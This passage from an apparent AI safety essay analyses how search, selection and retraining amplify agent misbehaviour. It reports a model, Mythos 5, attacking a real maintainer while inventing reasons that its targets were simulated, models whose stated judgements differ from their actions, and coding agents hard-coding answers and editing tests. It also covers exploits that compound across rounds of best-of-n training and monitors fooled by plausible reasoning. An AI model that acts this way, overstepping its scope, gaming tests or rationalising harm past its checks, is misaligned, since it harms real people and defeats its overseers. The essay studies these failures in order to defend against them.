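Step checks also help if they use their own evidence about who an action would affect, rather than relying on the proposer's account of what it is doing. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by asserting that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification that models gave for this belief, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. One of the most common was that the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, which found that the company's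 monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

### Ordinary steps, unacceptable plan

Suppose the proposer would refuse the harmful plan if it saw all of it. An agent has to get a late software release out by Friday. At four points it can take a routine shortcut: mark a failing test as unreliable, remove a reviewer who is on holiday, classify the change as minor, and switch on automatic merging. Engineers do each of these things for good reasons, but when the agent does all four, faulty code reaches customers without anyone having looked at it.

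Suppose a task offers four shortcuts, and the proposer takes each one 30% of the time, regardless of its earlier choices. It then takes all four in 0.8% of runs. If search samples four candidates at each point and a scorer that rewards speed always prefers the shortcut, the share of runs that take all four rises to 33%. No candidate was unusual, so checks on individual steps would have given no grounds for rejecting any of them.

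The natural reply is to review whole plans. If the proposer would reject the complete plan 95% of the time, having it review the plan before anything runs lowers the 33% to 1.7%. The model is then checking its own plan, but there is some evidence that models judge a course of action better than they follow their own judgement.

Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary that Mythos 5 would have worked from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation. With about four clarifications added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But in the simulation, with all 16 added, it continued attacking or preparing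 to attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also told it outright not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, and the sixth, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The steps in such an attack are hardly innocent, so this is only indirect evidence for reviewing plans like the Friday release. But it suggests that a separate question can bring out a judgement that the same model doesn't act on while working.

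The review has to be based on the right question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether continuing would harm a real person, the gap nearly disappeared for Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A review based on the first question would presumably have caught fewer of these models' attacks.

The reviewer also needs accurate facts. Mythos 5's original summary used words such as "persona" for real people, and the researchers had to correct this before running their experiments. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account could easily make the same mistakes.

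A search that chooses one step at a time may never write down a plan. A reviewer can instead read the steps already taken along with the next proposed step, and judge what they would accomplish together. This review has to happen before the step that can't be undone. Some of the step checks described earlier already read the agent's full history.

Selection rules that rank complete plans help most here. Choosing the best of ten complete plans for the Friday release would produce all four shortcuts at most 7.8% of the time, compared with 33% when search chooses at every step. Limiting the number of selections also helps, for the reasons given in the discussion of caps over many steps.

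### When search changes the context

The Friday example assumed that the proposer's habits stay the same throughout the task, but they may change. Imagine a coding agent that edits the tests in 0.1% of samples when it starts fresh. The rate rises to 5% once its transcript shows that it has hard-coded one expected answer, and to 30% after two. With four candidates per turn, the chance that search selects a candidate that edits the tests is at most 0.4% at the start, but it can reach 76% once search has selected two hard-coded answers. The limit on amplification still holds at every turn, but it now applies to a proposer whose behaviour in this context is already bad.

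Measuring divergence separately at each step can hide a large change in behaviour, because KL divergences add up over a run. Best-of-4 moves each step by at most 0.64 nats, but 20 such steps can add up to 12.7 nats. That is enough for search to always produce a behaviour that the proposer would produce in only about one in 300,000 runs without search.

The rates in the coding example are invented, but small changes in context can affect behaviour considerably. On a variant of the fictional dilemmas about sabotaging research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters before safety training.

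Long tasks can change behaviour without any search. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The model claimed increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. In a few answers from another experiment, the evidence the model cited included material it had posted itself. No scorer selected these outputs, but one that rewarded progress could well speed up the drift, since believing that the target is simulated removes a reason to stop.

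One can object that the problem lies in where developers measure, which they can change. They can save the states that a search reaches and sample the proposer again from there. Showing with 95% confidence that best-of-4 misbehaves at most 1% of the time from one such state takes about 1,200 samples without a failure. That is practical for a few dozen states. A large search passes through too many states to test them all, so it makes sense to concentrate on high-scoring branches, which the search will explore most.

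Another remedy is to give the proposer the original task and the current files but leave out the transcript. This keeps the proposer from imitating earlier shortcuts, except those still visible in the files. The agent also loses its record of what it has tried, which could be a serious drawback on a hard task.

Choosing among complete runs is a more principled way to avoid the problem. Selection happens only after the runs finish, so the proposer reaches each context as often as it would without search, and the usual limits on amplification apply to the run as a whole. This requires an environment where the unselected runs do no damage, such as a copy of the codebase.

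### When selection becomes training

A developer may train the proposer to imitate the outputs that search selected. This can turn behaviour that only search produced into the model's normal behaviour.

Suppose an exploit appears in 1 of 100,000 samples and always gets the top score. A developer runs best-of-10 on many prompts, trains the model to reproduce the winners exactly, and repeats the process with the new model.

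| Round | Exploit rate before selection | Exploit rate among the winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 63% |

If the model imitates each round's winners perfectly and the scorer doesn't change, five rounds of best-of-10 are equivalent to one round of best-of-100,000. Each round's winners are at most 1.4 nats from the current model, but by the fifth round they can be 10.5 nats from the original.

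Real training doesn't make a model imitate the selected responses perfectly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 responses to dilemmas resembling those in the test, using a judging model to keep only responses that resisted temptation. Perfect imitation would have brought misbehaviour close to zero, but it fell only from 22% to 15% on the test. Choosing responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in training worked even worse. Changing the responses to explain the reasons for behaving well helped much more.

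That could be mildly reassuring, since a bad habit may be just as hard to pass on by selection alone. But training can also spread a habit further than intended. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier findings that fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave broadly. The table could therefore be wrong in either direction.

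Putting past winners into the prompt as examples is a milder form of feedback than training on them, because deleting the examples restores the original context, while deleting them from a training set after training doesn't undo the training.

### Does a safety case for imitation survive further learning?

Alignment researchers debated a more general form of this problem in a forum exchange about training AI to imitate people. One side held that a system trained purely by imitation is probably safe. The other objected that such a system couldn't learn as people do over months or years, so developers would have to add another way of learning. The system would then be only partly an imitator, and the argument for its safety would no longer apply. The objector gave the example of an agent that learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it then trains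 to maximise its score.

The defender replied that the extra learning need not have a different goal. People learn, so a good enough imitation of a person would also learn, in the way that person does.

To test this claim, the objector proposed a thought experiment with AlphaZero, which improves at chess by playing itself and training on the results of its searches. An ordinary network is trained on a record of AlphaZero's progress up to grandmaster level. The objector was sure that this network could not continue the improvement to a far superhuman level without further training or games against itself. The defender at first agreed, but later said that a future imitator could do so if it had access to a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero does. Another participant argued that a language model could carry out the search in its own text by writing down positions, estimating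 their values and revising the estimates.

I think these replies make the capability more plausible but weaken much of the safety argument. An imitator that plays millions of games and keeps whatever wins is selecting by score again, even if the search happens inside its own text. Its later play then depends increasingly on what wins and less on the people or programs it first imitated. An imitator that learned only the way a kind person learns might stay kind, but someone would have to show that it did.

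Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from their documents and alignment data survived later reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving, so the objection doesn't prove that further learning will ruin good behaviour. Anthropic's training mix included environments that rewarded harmlessness, while the Pac-Man agent's training did not. The effect of further learning on a disposition seems to depend on whether any of the new training still rewards it.

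The selection rules can still help if the developer counts all the rounds together and measures the exploit rate again after each one. Checking the winners before training on them also helps, and this check can be slower and stricter than a check on an agent's actions because nobody is waiting for the result. The surest way to stop the compounding is to draw every round's candidates from the original model, but this also gives up the compounding gains in ability, which are usually why developers train on the winners.
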